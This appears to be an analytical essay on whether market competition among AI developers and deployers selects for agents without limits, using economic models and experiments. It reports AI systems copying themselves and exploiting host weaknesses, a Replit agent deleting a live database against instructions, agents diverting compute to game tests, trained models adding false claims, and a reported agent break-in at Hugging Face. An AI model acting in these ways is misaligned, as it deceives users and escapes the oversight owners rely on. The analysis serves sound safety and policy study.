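Their objection is strong against the prediction that commercial agents will develop a drive for self-preservation. It is a weaker reason to expect bounded goals to survive. A laundry's owner, who selects an agent's traits as a breeder would, wants profit, perhaps among other things, and will probably remove a cap on the agent's goal if it seems to cost too much.

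Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that copy themselves and compete without human supervision, which they call "going feral". In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry accepts that Darwinian selection reliably produces selfish and aggressive creatures and works as well in computers as in living things. The dispute is largely about how close AI is to going feral.

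Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting and have made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test of when a deployment becomes able to evolve.

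Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and tests are likely to miss rare failures. Suppose an agent does something disastrous on one working day in 10,000. A trial of 1,000 days has a 90 per cent chance of missing this. If 10,000 laundries then adopt the agent, they will have about one disaster a day between them.

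### Four things that selection could act on

In an ordinary commercial market, people still decide which agents to run, but competition can act on four different things.

| What selection acts on | How it varies | How it spreads | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training methods, prices, trained-in limits | Sales and investment pay for growth; competitors copy its methods | It runs out of money or another company buys it |
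| Deployer | Goals, prices, share of profit reinvested | It opens new sites; competitors copy its practices | Losses exhaust its reserves, or its owner closes it |
| Model | Data, training, version | The developer runs more copies and builds later models from it | The developer retires it or customers switch |
| Instructions and permissions | Wording, caps, budgets, authority to act | Someone pastes them into another agent | The owner rewrites them, or the deployer closes |

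A developer, its model, the firm using that model and the instructions given to the firm's agent can survive or fail separately. A developer whose sales are growing may retire an old model. Every laundry that used the model must then switch, including those that were doing well with it. A laundry whose agent had excellent instructions can also close because its rent was too high, and fifty other companies may still use the same instructions.

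A firm that adopts a model gets all of its traits together, so a trait can spread without helping the firms that use the model. Suppose a developer trains its model never to write to strangers, and the model costs half as much as competing models. Most laundries in a city might choose it for the price. The restriction would spread with the model, even if each laundry lost a few hotel contracts because its agent couldn't write to new hotels.

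Selection can also favour different behaviour in developers and deployers. A developer that charges by the token earns more when agents do a lot of reasoning, as long as customers stay, while a deployer that pays the bill, such as a laundry, benefits when its agent reaches the same result with less reasoning.

An agent's instructions and permissions are the easiest parts to change. Agents can also pass on what they have learned, which animals cannot do through their genes. If a laundry's agent notes that a hotel always pays late, the owner can give this note to every new agent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in announcing the *Evolvable AI* paper, pointed out that AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations.

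### Exact copies and overnight changes

The selection argument holds only if decision rules persist as firms grow, a condition Winter found missing from Alchian's account. AI agents can meet this condition better than people can. A laundry can run the same model with the same instructions at its second site as at its first, and although models usually vary their answers somewhat, no human firm can copy its decision rules as exactly.

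The same technology makes it easy to abandon a rule. A deployer can switch all its agents to a new design overnight and keep its vans, customers and money, so a design can disappear from a market without any firm leaving it.

One of Hendrycks's own examples shows competition eliminating an ordinary software product but not the company that made it. Microsoft's browser Internet Explorer lost its users to better ones such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Microsoft survived and now offers Edge, which is built on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

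The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as a general description of evolution, can separate the growth of firms from changes within them. If z measures a trait and w is the factor by which each firm grows, the change in the average trait is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

Bars mark averages, and Δz is the change in the trait within a firm. The first term measures selection in the strict sense and depends on the covariance between growth and the trait. The second term covers learning, copying and anything else that changes firms from within.

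Suppose laundries with capped agents hold half of the city's laundry capital. In one year, every capped laundry grows by 2 per cent and every other laundry by 6 per cent. Owners with a fifth of the capped capital then lift their caps. The capped share falls from 50 to 39.2 per cent. The difference in growth accounts for 1.0 percentage point of the decline, and the owners' decisions account for the other 9.8.

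Copying can complete such a change quickly. Suppose 1 per cent of equal-sized laundries use a more profitable set of instructions, and each month every owner compares results with one randomly chosen competitor and copies whoever earned more. The better instructions reach 99 per cent of the laundries in about nine months. If luck affects monthly profits so much that laundries with the better instructions earn more in only 64 per cent of comparisons with the others, the spread takes about 33 months. If nobody copies and laundries with the better instructions grow 5 percentage points a year faster than the others, the spread takes 184 years.

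An owner can rarely read a competitor's instructions. The owner sees the competitor's lower prices or new hotel customer and has to guess what caused them. Some owners will copy the wrong thing, such as a weekend surcharge that had nothing to do with the competitor's success.

Boudry and Friederich consider borrowing between companies a reason to doubt the comparison with biology, because selection weakens when innovations pass from one line of descent to another. This is a good objection to the idea that small changes will accumulate slowly within separate lines of agents. But borrowing can still eliminate a single trait, such as a cap, much faster than the growth and closure of firms can.

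### A market of arithmetic agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether competition could change a population of AI agents that did not know they were competing. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each round, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

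Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer also brought a fine of 500. In the token market, there was no fine, but the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The agents never learned the payment rule or their results, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

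The rewriting might have changed the prompts in a particular direction even without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore added a neutral condition with no money, in which two randomly chosen agents disappeared each round and randomly chosen parents supplied the replacements. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Agents replaced per run | Final share of the largest founding line |
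|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | about 19 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | about 50 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 50 | 32% |

In the accuracy market, an agent had to answer 80 per cent of the problems correctly to break even. At the initial accuracy of 37 per cent, it lost an average of 215 units a round and could last about five rounds. Prompts telling agents to work step by step and double-check their calculations became more common. In the token market, the successful prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

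Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market did not reward wrong answers. Agents that write out their working get more answers right, so selection for short answers removed the working and lowered accuracy. Accuracy and token use were what biologists call correlated traits, with a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. A laundry that chooses its agents by their running costs could similarly, and unintentionally, end up with agents that no longer check delivery addresses.

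Answers also became longer and more accurate in the neutral condition, though these changes were not statistically significant. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute the higher accuracy in the accuracy market and both declines in the token market to selection, but not the rise in token use in the accuracy market.

The experiment reproduces Alchian's argument about selection without foresight, since no agent was trying to make a profit. The token market favoured agents whose instructions limited their effort, because effort cost money and nobody checked the answers. The experiment therefore does not show that selection favours agents with unlimited goals. At the end, the average survivor used 160 tokens an answer and was still losing 60 units a round, so more bankruptcies would have followed.

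Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and adjusted some settings in a pilot study. Their agents could not trade, bargain or set prices. The researchers compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies and copies the best solutions, with money as the score. The result shows that market rules can be enough to change agents' behaviour, but not how often this happens outside the experiment.

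### When every copy shares the same risk

The arithmetic market did not test one danger of exact copying. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studied this danger with a mathematical model and small neural networks, not with a market of language-model agents. Its unit of selection is a lineage, meaning all the copies of one agent.

Each copy must choose between completing its task and observing a rule of conduct. A laundry's agent, for instance, might accept a rush order that it may not be able to deliver on time, or refuse it. In each generation, the environment rewards only one of the two actions, and it is the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action produce m copies each, and the rest produce none. If the task action is the rewarded one with probability p, and a share f of the lineage takes it, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

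log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Long-run growth is highest when f equals p, as for the investor who bets 60 per cent on wet summers because 60 per cent of summers are wet. Suppose accepting rush orders is the right choice in 80 per cent of generations, and only successful copies reproduce, each leaving two copies in the next generation. A lineage in which 80 per cent of the copies accept typically grows by 21 per cent a generation. A lineage in which all copies accept doubles each generation until refusal is the right choice, which first happens in the fifth generation on average, and then disappears.

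The best choice for one copy is therefore not the best for the lineage. A copy that always accepts is right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for a copy in the mixed lineage. An owner comparing individual agents would prefer the copy that always accepts, but if every owner chose it, one bad week could discredit that design everywhere. The result depends on shared risk, because if every copy faced separate circumstances, always accepting would be best for the lineage too. If the circumstances are common to all copies half of the time, the best share of acceptances is 88 per cent.

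Brennan and colleagues also asked what happens when an environment rewards only completed tasks, as when a deployer judges its agents solely by the number of orders they fill. Selection then favours lineages that always choose the task, whatever goals their designers gave them.

One experiment tested whether behaviour learned from people survives when only the task is rewarded. Small networks trained for 20,000 generations on rewards that stood for human judgements, then for 3,000 on rewards for the task alone. They faced 144 situations, including 60 in which people never reward breaking the rule. One network learned to predict which action people would reward and kept training on its whole history. After about 21 task-only exposures to each situation, it broke the rule in those 60 situations 12 per cent of the time. Networks that trained only on the newest observation broke it more than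 97 per cent of the time after 3.5 exposures. Whether the learned behaviour survives therefore depends partly on how much of the old experience a developer keeps in the training data.

A fixed prohibition cannot wear away like this, but it can be a mistake. If people reward the forbidden action 5 per cent of the time and an unrewarded copy leaves no successors, a lineage that never takes the action disappears after 20 exposures on average. But a real laundry that refuses a profitable order usually keeps its agent, and Brennan and colleagues show that always refusing can be the best policy when refusing agents keep some of their copies. They also stress that their networks do not establish how deployed language models behave.

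### Models trained to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed the models themselves, whereas the arithmetic market kept the models the same and changed their instructions. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

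El and Zou had a model write two competing messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities who chose between them. They trained the model to produce messages like the one most of the simulated people preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each message. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, minus 50 percentage points, and the last two columns give the share of messages with false claims.

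| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the election statements and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media.

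Real people shown the Llama sales pitches preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. Training on simulated customers can therefore make a model more persuasive to real ones, at least for this task.

The evidence that dishonesty produced the gains is weaker. In Llama's sales pitches, false claims rose by only about 0.3 percentage points. Even if each additional false claim had turned a certain defeat into a certain win, this increase could explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, most of the improvement must have come from other changes in the writing. Dishonesty may have been a correlated trait, like inaccuracy in the token market. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so their results don't show how much any training on the models' own messages would have changed them. A neutral condition,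 with training on randomly chosen messages, could have shown this.

No company grows or closes in this experiment. It corresponds to a deployer that keeps retraining its agent on whatever sells, which is learning rather than selection in the strict sense. The simulated customers never found out what they had bought, so the result could still matter for selection if a false claim raises sales today and doesn't bring complaints until next year.

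### From artificial markets to real ones

Researchers can use small artificial markets to find out which traits change together, because they can repeat them, remove the selection and read every prompt. These markets cannot show how fast selection works in real ones. In the token market, the leading line of agents grew from one agent in 20 to 93 per cent of the population in 25 rounds. With a growth gap of 5 percentage points a year, the same rise would take about 110 years. Luck also contributed, since the leading line reached 32 per cent in the neutral condition. The researchers also decided in advance that copies of the best agents would replace the bankrupt ones, whereas copying in a real market depends on what owners notice and choose to imitate.

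The arithmetic agents' earnings also did not depend on what the other agents did, though in most real markets they would. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents decided how much to give one another, and the more successful half survived each of ten generations. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. A generous agent could therefore do well in one population and badly in the other, though the experiment could not separate the effect of selection from that of a bias in how new agents wrote their strategies.

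Suppose laundries often pair up to take hotel contracts too large for one of them, and their agents negotiate how to split a $100 profit. Two accommodating agents take $50 each. A haggler paired with an accommodating agent takes $80 and leaves it $20. Two hagglers argue so long that they earn only $10 each. If a share h of the agents are hagglers and pairs form at random, a haggler earns 80 − 70h dollars on average and an accommodating agent earns 50 − 30h.

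Hagglers earn more than accommodating agents when they are rare, so they spread, but they earn less once they exceed three quarters of the agents. Selection therefore stops at 75 per cent hagglers and 25 per cent accommodating agents, with both types earning $27.50, down from the $50 everyone earned before the first haggler arrived. The stable ranking premise fails because neither type is always more profitable.

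The outcome changes again if agents can choose their partners. If accommodating agents recognize one another and refuse to work with anyone else, they earn $50 each, while the hagglers can deal only with each other and earn $10 each.

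## When a bounded agent puts its deployer at a disadvantage

Hagglers spread among accommodating agents because they took a larger share of each deal. Similar reasoning seems to apply to bounded agents in general. Agents without limits earn more for the companies that deploy them, and those companies outgrow the rest until bounded agents disappear.

If firms whose agents have limits grew two percentage points a year more slowly than their rivals, competition would take centuries to eliminate them. Firms could remove the limits within months by copying their rivals, but owners have a reason to do this only if the limits make a company less profitable. That depends on what the limits cost and on who pays when an agent without them causes damage.

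### A maximizing company with agents that stop

Companies have always pursued profit through people who do not pursue it themselves. A laundry driver who delivers forty bags and goes home is not trying to maximize the company's profit, and neither is a bookkeeper who closes the month's accounts. The owner maximizes profit by deciding which jobs should exist and when to change them. The claim that unbounded agents earn more is based on confusing the agent's goal with the company's.

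AI agents can fit into a company in the same way. Suppose the owner of the order-filling laundry adds an agent that writes to ten hotels every Monday and another that collects three detergent quotes every month. Each agent stops when it finishes its task, but together they do much of what the profit-raising agent does. The company still misses any opportunity that nobody thought to assign an agent to pursue, and the owner has to spend time thinking of new tasks.

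Many companies were using bounded agents in 2025. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks, with discretion only within each task. In the survey, 68 per cent of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. These deployers cared about profit, since 80 per cent of respondents said they used agents to increase productivity.

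*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) found a similar pattern in interviews at twelve companies, none of which used agents in production at the two highest levels of autonomy on the paper's scale. Adoption depended on whether a company could limit an agent's outputs and its access to information well enough to use it safely.

Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and studied only systems that had reached users, so their percentages may not be typical. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes the limits on agents to the unreliability of current models, which suggests that companies will loosen those limits as models improve. Pan and colleagues, however, think human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice.

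### What each kind of limit costs

A capped goal costs the deployer money only when profitable work remains after the agent reaches the cap. If the laundry's agent stops at 200 loads and customers bring in 200, the laundry loses nothing. If they bring in 260, it loses the profit on 60 loads unless the owner raises the cap or gives the extra work to someone else.

Limited effort matters only when more reasoning would change the result. Suppose planning a van route at low effort costs $1 and finds a good route 90 per cent of the time, while high effort costs $4 and finds one 95 per cent of the time. If a good route is worth $40, the extra effort brings in $2 on average and costs $3, so a profit-maximizing owner chooses low effort. If a good route is worth $100, the extra effort brings in $5 on average, so the owner chooses high effort.

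*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a research survey, describes a simple system called Agentless that matched more elaborate agents at a lower cost. It locates a software fault, patches it and tests the patch in a fixed order. But when an agent does the work of doctors or senior engineers, limiting its effort to save money may be a mistake. Pan and colleagues' interviewees considered the cost of running even the most powerful models negligible compared with such experts' pay.

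How much a resource limit reduces an agent's task success depends on how close the limit is to what the work normally requires. *Trident* (2026), a design for protecting agents from attacks, can cap an agent's information budget, measured in bits. A 32-bit cap reduced task success under attack from 54.2 to 49.0 per cent with GPT-4.1, and by 8 to 15 percentage points with other models. Caps based on what agents had needed in runs without attacks reduced success by only 1 to 5 points. These estimates come from replaying recorded runs and counting every run over the cap as a failure, but an agent that could see its remaining budget might have planned to stay within it.

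Limiting an agent's scope can cost its deployer money. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) reports that restricting an agent's tools cut catastrophic failures from 4.48 to 0.60 per cent, but also cut task success from 84.51 to 60.06 per cent. At those rates, the restriction is worthwhile only if a catastrophic failure costs more than about 6.3 times what a completed task is worth. Wiping a customer database would easily cost that much, but sending a van to the wrong hotel probably would not.

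Deployers can also choose something in between. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), a looser risk budget let agents complete more work but also let through more high-risk steps. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes giving an agent a permission budget that refills over time. The agent sees how much of the budget each action would use and can choose a plan that needs less authority. The proposal is partly a response to people's tendency to grant broad permissions.

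A narrow scope can even raise profit. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, recall Thomas Schelling's insight that a negotiator whose incentives differ from the owner's can get better terms. Suppose a hotel would pay up to $10 a load and washing costs the laundry $8. If the laundry's agent may accept any price above $8, it might settle for $9. If the hotel knows that the agent cannot accept less than $9.50, it may pay $9.50. But if the hotel's agent also cannot pay more than $8.50, they make no deal, and the two companies lose the $2 a load they could have shared. Hadfield and Koh warn that competition in designing such agents could destroy gains in this way.

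All of this assumes the limit holds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Denying the agent access to the database would have been a more dependable limit.

### The pressure to remove limits

Gwern argues in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push companies to give AI more autonomy. The essay compares tool AIs, which give information and leave people to act on it, with agent AIs, which act themselves. Customers generally want results. For example, someone who asks for driving directions wants to get somewhere, and would often rather not drive.

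People also slow AI systems down. Suppose a laundry's agent takes ten minutes to prepare a quote and the owner takes another ten to approve it. Without the approval, the laundry could send quotes twice as fast. If a better model prepares the quote in one minute, dropping the approval makes the process eleven times as fast. As AI improves, human approval therefore slows the process more, relative to running without it.

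It may also become less useful. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, human players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, were increasingly deciding games.

Speed matters more in some businesses than in others. A high-frequency trading firm that waited for human approval could not compete, but 66 per cent of the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey could take minutes or longer to respond. A firm can also stop approving individual decisions while keeping other limits. Knight Capital, a trading firm Gwern mentions, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. An automatic ceiling on its total position could have limited the loss without slowing normal trades.

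Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool, since an agent can choose to only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent can learn when acting will help. It also leaves out how others respond to the agent's options, so it fails in the hotel negotiation, where the laundry got a better price because it had fewer options.

The essay's other main argument is that AI systems learn better when they can choose their own data, experiments and computation. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, but became superhuman only by playing against itself. This gives developers a reason to train models by having them act, but it doesn't give a laundry a reason to set an open-ended goal for the resulting model. A model that fills 200 orders and stops is already an agent in Gwern's sense, and it benefits from the better training too.

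Gwern expects the pressure towards autonomy to persist, but accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the change. Gwern also points readers to Eric Drexler's opposing argument that narrow tools will win economically.

Users are already loosening some limits on agents. *The human in the loop illusion*, from Resilient Cyber, cites Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests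 that they had stopped approving every step and were supervising the work more generally.

An agent might also remove its own limit. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can turn itself into a maximizer as an easy way to reach its target. The change can only raise the expected value of its actions, unless others penalize it.

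A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5. As a maximizer she would wait for the 10, which raises it to 9.

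Another reader objected that Sally still values the tenth paperclip, and that she would gain nothing by becoming a maximizer if she placed no value on more than nine. Armstrong replied that such an agent already maximizes a capped quantity, and that the disagreement was about definitions. The difference matters for deployers, though, because Armstrong's argument applies to an agent that settles for less than it would like, not to one that places no value on more. An agent that aims to wash 190 to 210 loads would do worse by handing control to a program that washed as many as possible.

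Even an agent with a capped goal could create a maximizing helper to make sure it reaches that goal, so a deployer may also need to limit the agent's scope. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong made a similar but weaker argument about tools. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan, the plan may be to use the AI itself as an agent, though a person would still have to accept that plan.

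### Profit after losses

Comparisons of what bounded and unbounded agents earn can leave out rare losses. Suppose an unbounded agent earns its deployer 12 a year for every 100 of capital, and a bounded agent earns 10. The unbounded agent also has a yearly chance p of causing an event that costs 40, such as a ruinous contract or a leak of customers' data. On average it then earns 12 − 40p, so the bounded agent is more profitable once p exceeds 5 per cent. (If the bounded agent carries some risk too, p is the difference between the two risks.)

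If the deployer bears only a quarter of the loss and other people bear the rest, the deployer's average profit from the unbounded agent becomes 12 − 10p, and the threshold rises to 20 per cent.

| Yearly risk | Unbounded agent: average profit for the deployer | Unbounded agent: average result for everyone | Bounded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.8 | 11.2 | 10 |
| 10% | 11.0 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 25% | 9.5 | 2.0 | 10 |

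At any risk between 5 and 20 per cent, the market favours the agent that costs society more. In general, the threshold equals the extra profit divided by the part of the loss that the deployer bears. If the developer of the unbounded agent charges 1 more for it, the extra profit falls from 2 to 1 and both thresholds halve.

Deployers can avoid part of a loss for several reasons. An owner who put in 10 of the company's 100 in capital and borrowed the rest can lose only about 10 if the company fails, whatever a court decides. The law may also not hold the deployer responsible. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could not have foreseen or controlled. Employers and other principals are normally liable only for what their agents do within their actual or apparent authority. It is unclear how courts should apply such rules to an AI agent whose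 only instruction is to make $1 million. Hadfield and Koh discuss the option of registering every agent to a person or company accountable for all its actions. This would bring the threshold back to 5 per cent for a deployer with enough money to pay.

Losses reduce long-run growth slightly more than they reduce average profit, because they compound. If a deployer bears the whole loss and reinvests everything, the bounded agent gives faster long-run growth once the yearly risk exceeds 4.1 per cent. A single loss event cancels the lead over the bounded agent built up in about 23 years without one.

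Competitors may copy the unbounded agent long before then. At a yearly risk of 10 per cent, its deployer has a 59 per cent chance of going five years without an event. During that time the deployer earns more than companies with bounded agents, so owners who judge by recent results have good reason to copy the unbounded agent's instructions.

### Whether customers pay for reliability

A deployer could also make up for a bounded agent's lower earnings by charging more. If the laundry takes in $150 a year for every $100 of capital, a price increase of 1.3 per cent would bring in the missing $2. A hotel might accept the higher price from a laundry that never promises towels it cannot deliver.

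Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in reliability. Suppose each completes 90 per cent of its tasks correctly. One always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, such as laundry orders with silk, while the other has a 10 per cent chance of failing on every task. The owner can wash the silk by hand but has to check everything the second agent does. Rabanser and colleagues measure this consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the chance of success on each task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.64.

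A study of 15 models on two benchmarks found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. According to the same study, a less capable system can be highly reliable within its range. This supports limiting an agent to tasks it handles consistently, although the limit alone does not make the agent reliable.

People care about reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 38 per cent of practitioners gave top priority to technical performance, which includes reliability, and 17 per cent to compliance. But neither result shows how much customers would pay for reliability. Customers also have to be able to recognize it, and a hotel cannot tell from a month's service which laundry's agent is more likely to cause a rare disaster.

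### Pinter's model of diverted computing capacity

Some losses spread far beyond a deployer and its customers. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether market prices can restrain AI agents whose behaviour puts the whole economy at risk.

In the model, each company gives an agent computing capacity A. The agent uses part of it for useful work and diverts an amount b to a task the owner did not authorize, such as gaming a performance test. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot control how it divides the capacity. The agent chooses b to maximize

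m × Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

Here Π is the company's profit from useful work and ψ is the weight the agent gives to its test score. A smaller b₀ makes the benefit of further diversion fall faster. The term m is the share of profit the company expects to keep, given the chance of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output.

The chance of a common loss is 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is the total capacity that agents divert and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. Pinter cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of harm beyond the deployer.

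An agent that diverts anything stops when a little more diversion would add as much to its score as it takes from expected profit. Wages affect this choice. When agents do less useful work, companies need fewer workers and wages fall. Labour and useful AI work complement each other, so lower wages make the next unit of useful work more profitable. With Pinter's illustrative values, halving one company's useful AI work raises the profit from its next unit by 59 per cent. If every company's useful AI work halves, wages fall by 13 per cent and the profit from the next unit rises by 74 per cent. This gives the agents more reason to return to useful work, even without supervision.

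The common loss has the opposite effect. As agents divert more, companies expect to keep less of their profit, but the agents' test scores keep their value. This makes useful work less attractive and encourages more diversion. The feedback disappears if the common loss reduces the value of the scores by the same proportion as profit.

Depending on which force is stronger at each level of diversion, the same economy can have several equilibria. Pinter gives an example with three, in which a common loss destroys 99 per cent of output:

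| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Output before any common loss (no diversion = 100) | 99 | 92 | 66 |
| Chance of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |

Expectations can keep the economy in the high-diversion state. Agents that expect a common loss place little value on future profit, so they divert more, which makes the loss likely.

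Pinter then lets owners choose how much capacity to install. When all companies expand, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more. This makes a common loss more likely, so people lose output and agents divert even more. Each owner is too small to affect wages or the common risk, so each ignores these effects. If agents divert some capacity and the risk feedback is not too strong, a small coordinated cut in investment makes people better off. In one example, companies install 1 unit of capacity, while the best amount is about 0.86.

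The case for curbing investment can reverse when the economy has two sectors. Suppose final products combine software with devices. If the device makers install more AI capacity, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The software companies' agents then have more reason to do useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, an extra unit of capacity raises total diversion by 0.634 units in one sector but lowers it by 0.021 in the other. A small charge on capacity improves welfare if it applies only to the first sector and reduces welfare if it applies only to the second. Applying it to both still helps, because the gain from the first outweighs the loss from the second. The second sector still underinvested in 25 of 27 variations, but the underinvestment disappears if customers can easily substitute one product for the other.

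The result closest to bounding an agent concerns verification. Owners can pay for hidden tests that make scores harder to game, which reduces ψ. If all owners spend more on these tests without changing capacity, useful work increases and wages rise, which partly offsets the improvement, so welfare need not increase. If they instead move a little money from capacity to verification, welfare rises.

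Better verification reduces the risk all owners share, but a single owner gets almost none of that benefit. This is like the case in the break-even example where the owner bears none of the loss, and no level of risk makes the bounded agent more profitable. Owners still have a private reason to limit diversion, because it takes capacity away from paid work.

Pinter's estimates of the size of the problem are tentative. Pinter used four language models to generate twelve sets of plausible values for a hypothetical software industry. The central values imply that agents divert 1 to 7 per cent of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3 per cent, with a single equilibrium in every case. The models also generated 36 further scenarios, two of which imply yearly chances of 68 and 83 per cent. All these figures depend on values the models generated, and Pinter acknowledges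 that low diversion was largely an assumption in those values.

All companies in the main model are alike and their agents' goals never change, so the model cannot show which agents would spread. Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes model selection among the machines themselves. In their model, as Hadfield and Koh describe it, AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. If buyers cannot perfectly distinguish ordinary machines from mutants that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over in every stable equilibrium and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on machines that reproduce and buyers who cannot perfectly identify the mutants, so it is closer to Boudry and Friederich's feral AI than to a market in which owners decide which agents to run.

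## What has driven growth and failure among AI companies so far

Real AI developers differ from one another, unlike the companies in Pinter's main model, and in 2026 outsiders could compare their accounts for the first time. In October Anthropic published its S-1, the document in which a US company describes its finances before it first sells shares to the public. Journalists also obtained results that OpenAI had reported to its investors. There is no comparable record for deployers, because a business such as a laundry that uses an AI agent has no reason to publish its results. The evidence therefore mostly concerns developers.

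### Revenue, losses and investors' money

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic came close to breaking even, while OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of 15% of revenue | loss of 109% of revenue |
| Shares sold in November 2026 | $81.3 billion | $11 billion |
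| Valuation at that sale | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Commitments to future spending | $895 billion | more than $665 billion (July) |

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes Anthropic's results from its amended S-1. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects OpenAI's results from newspaper reports, and *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covers its funding and commitments. Adjusted results exclude costs such as share-based pay, and the two companies may exclude different ones.

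OpenAI depends on outside money, which Friedman mentioned in passing as an exception to his selection argument. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI lost $20.9 billion on its operations in 2025, on revenue of $13.1 billion. The $11 billion it raised in November 2026 would cover one more quarter like the third, and the $122 billion it raised in March would cover eleven such quarters.

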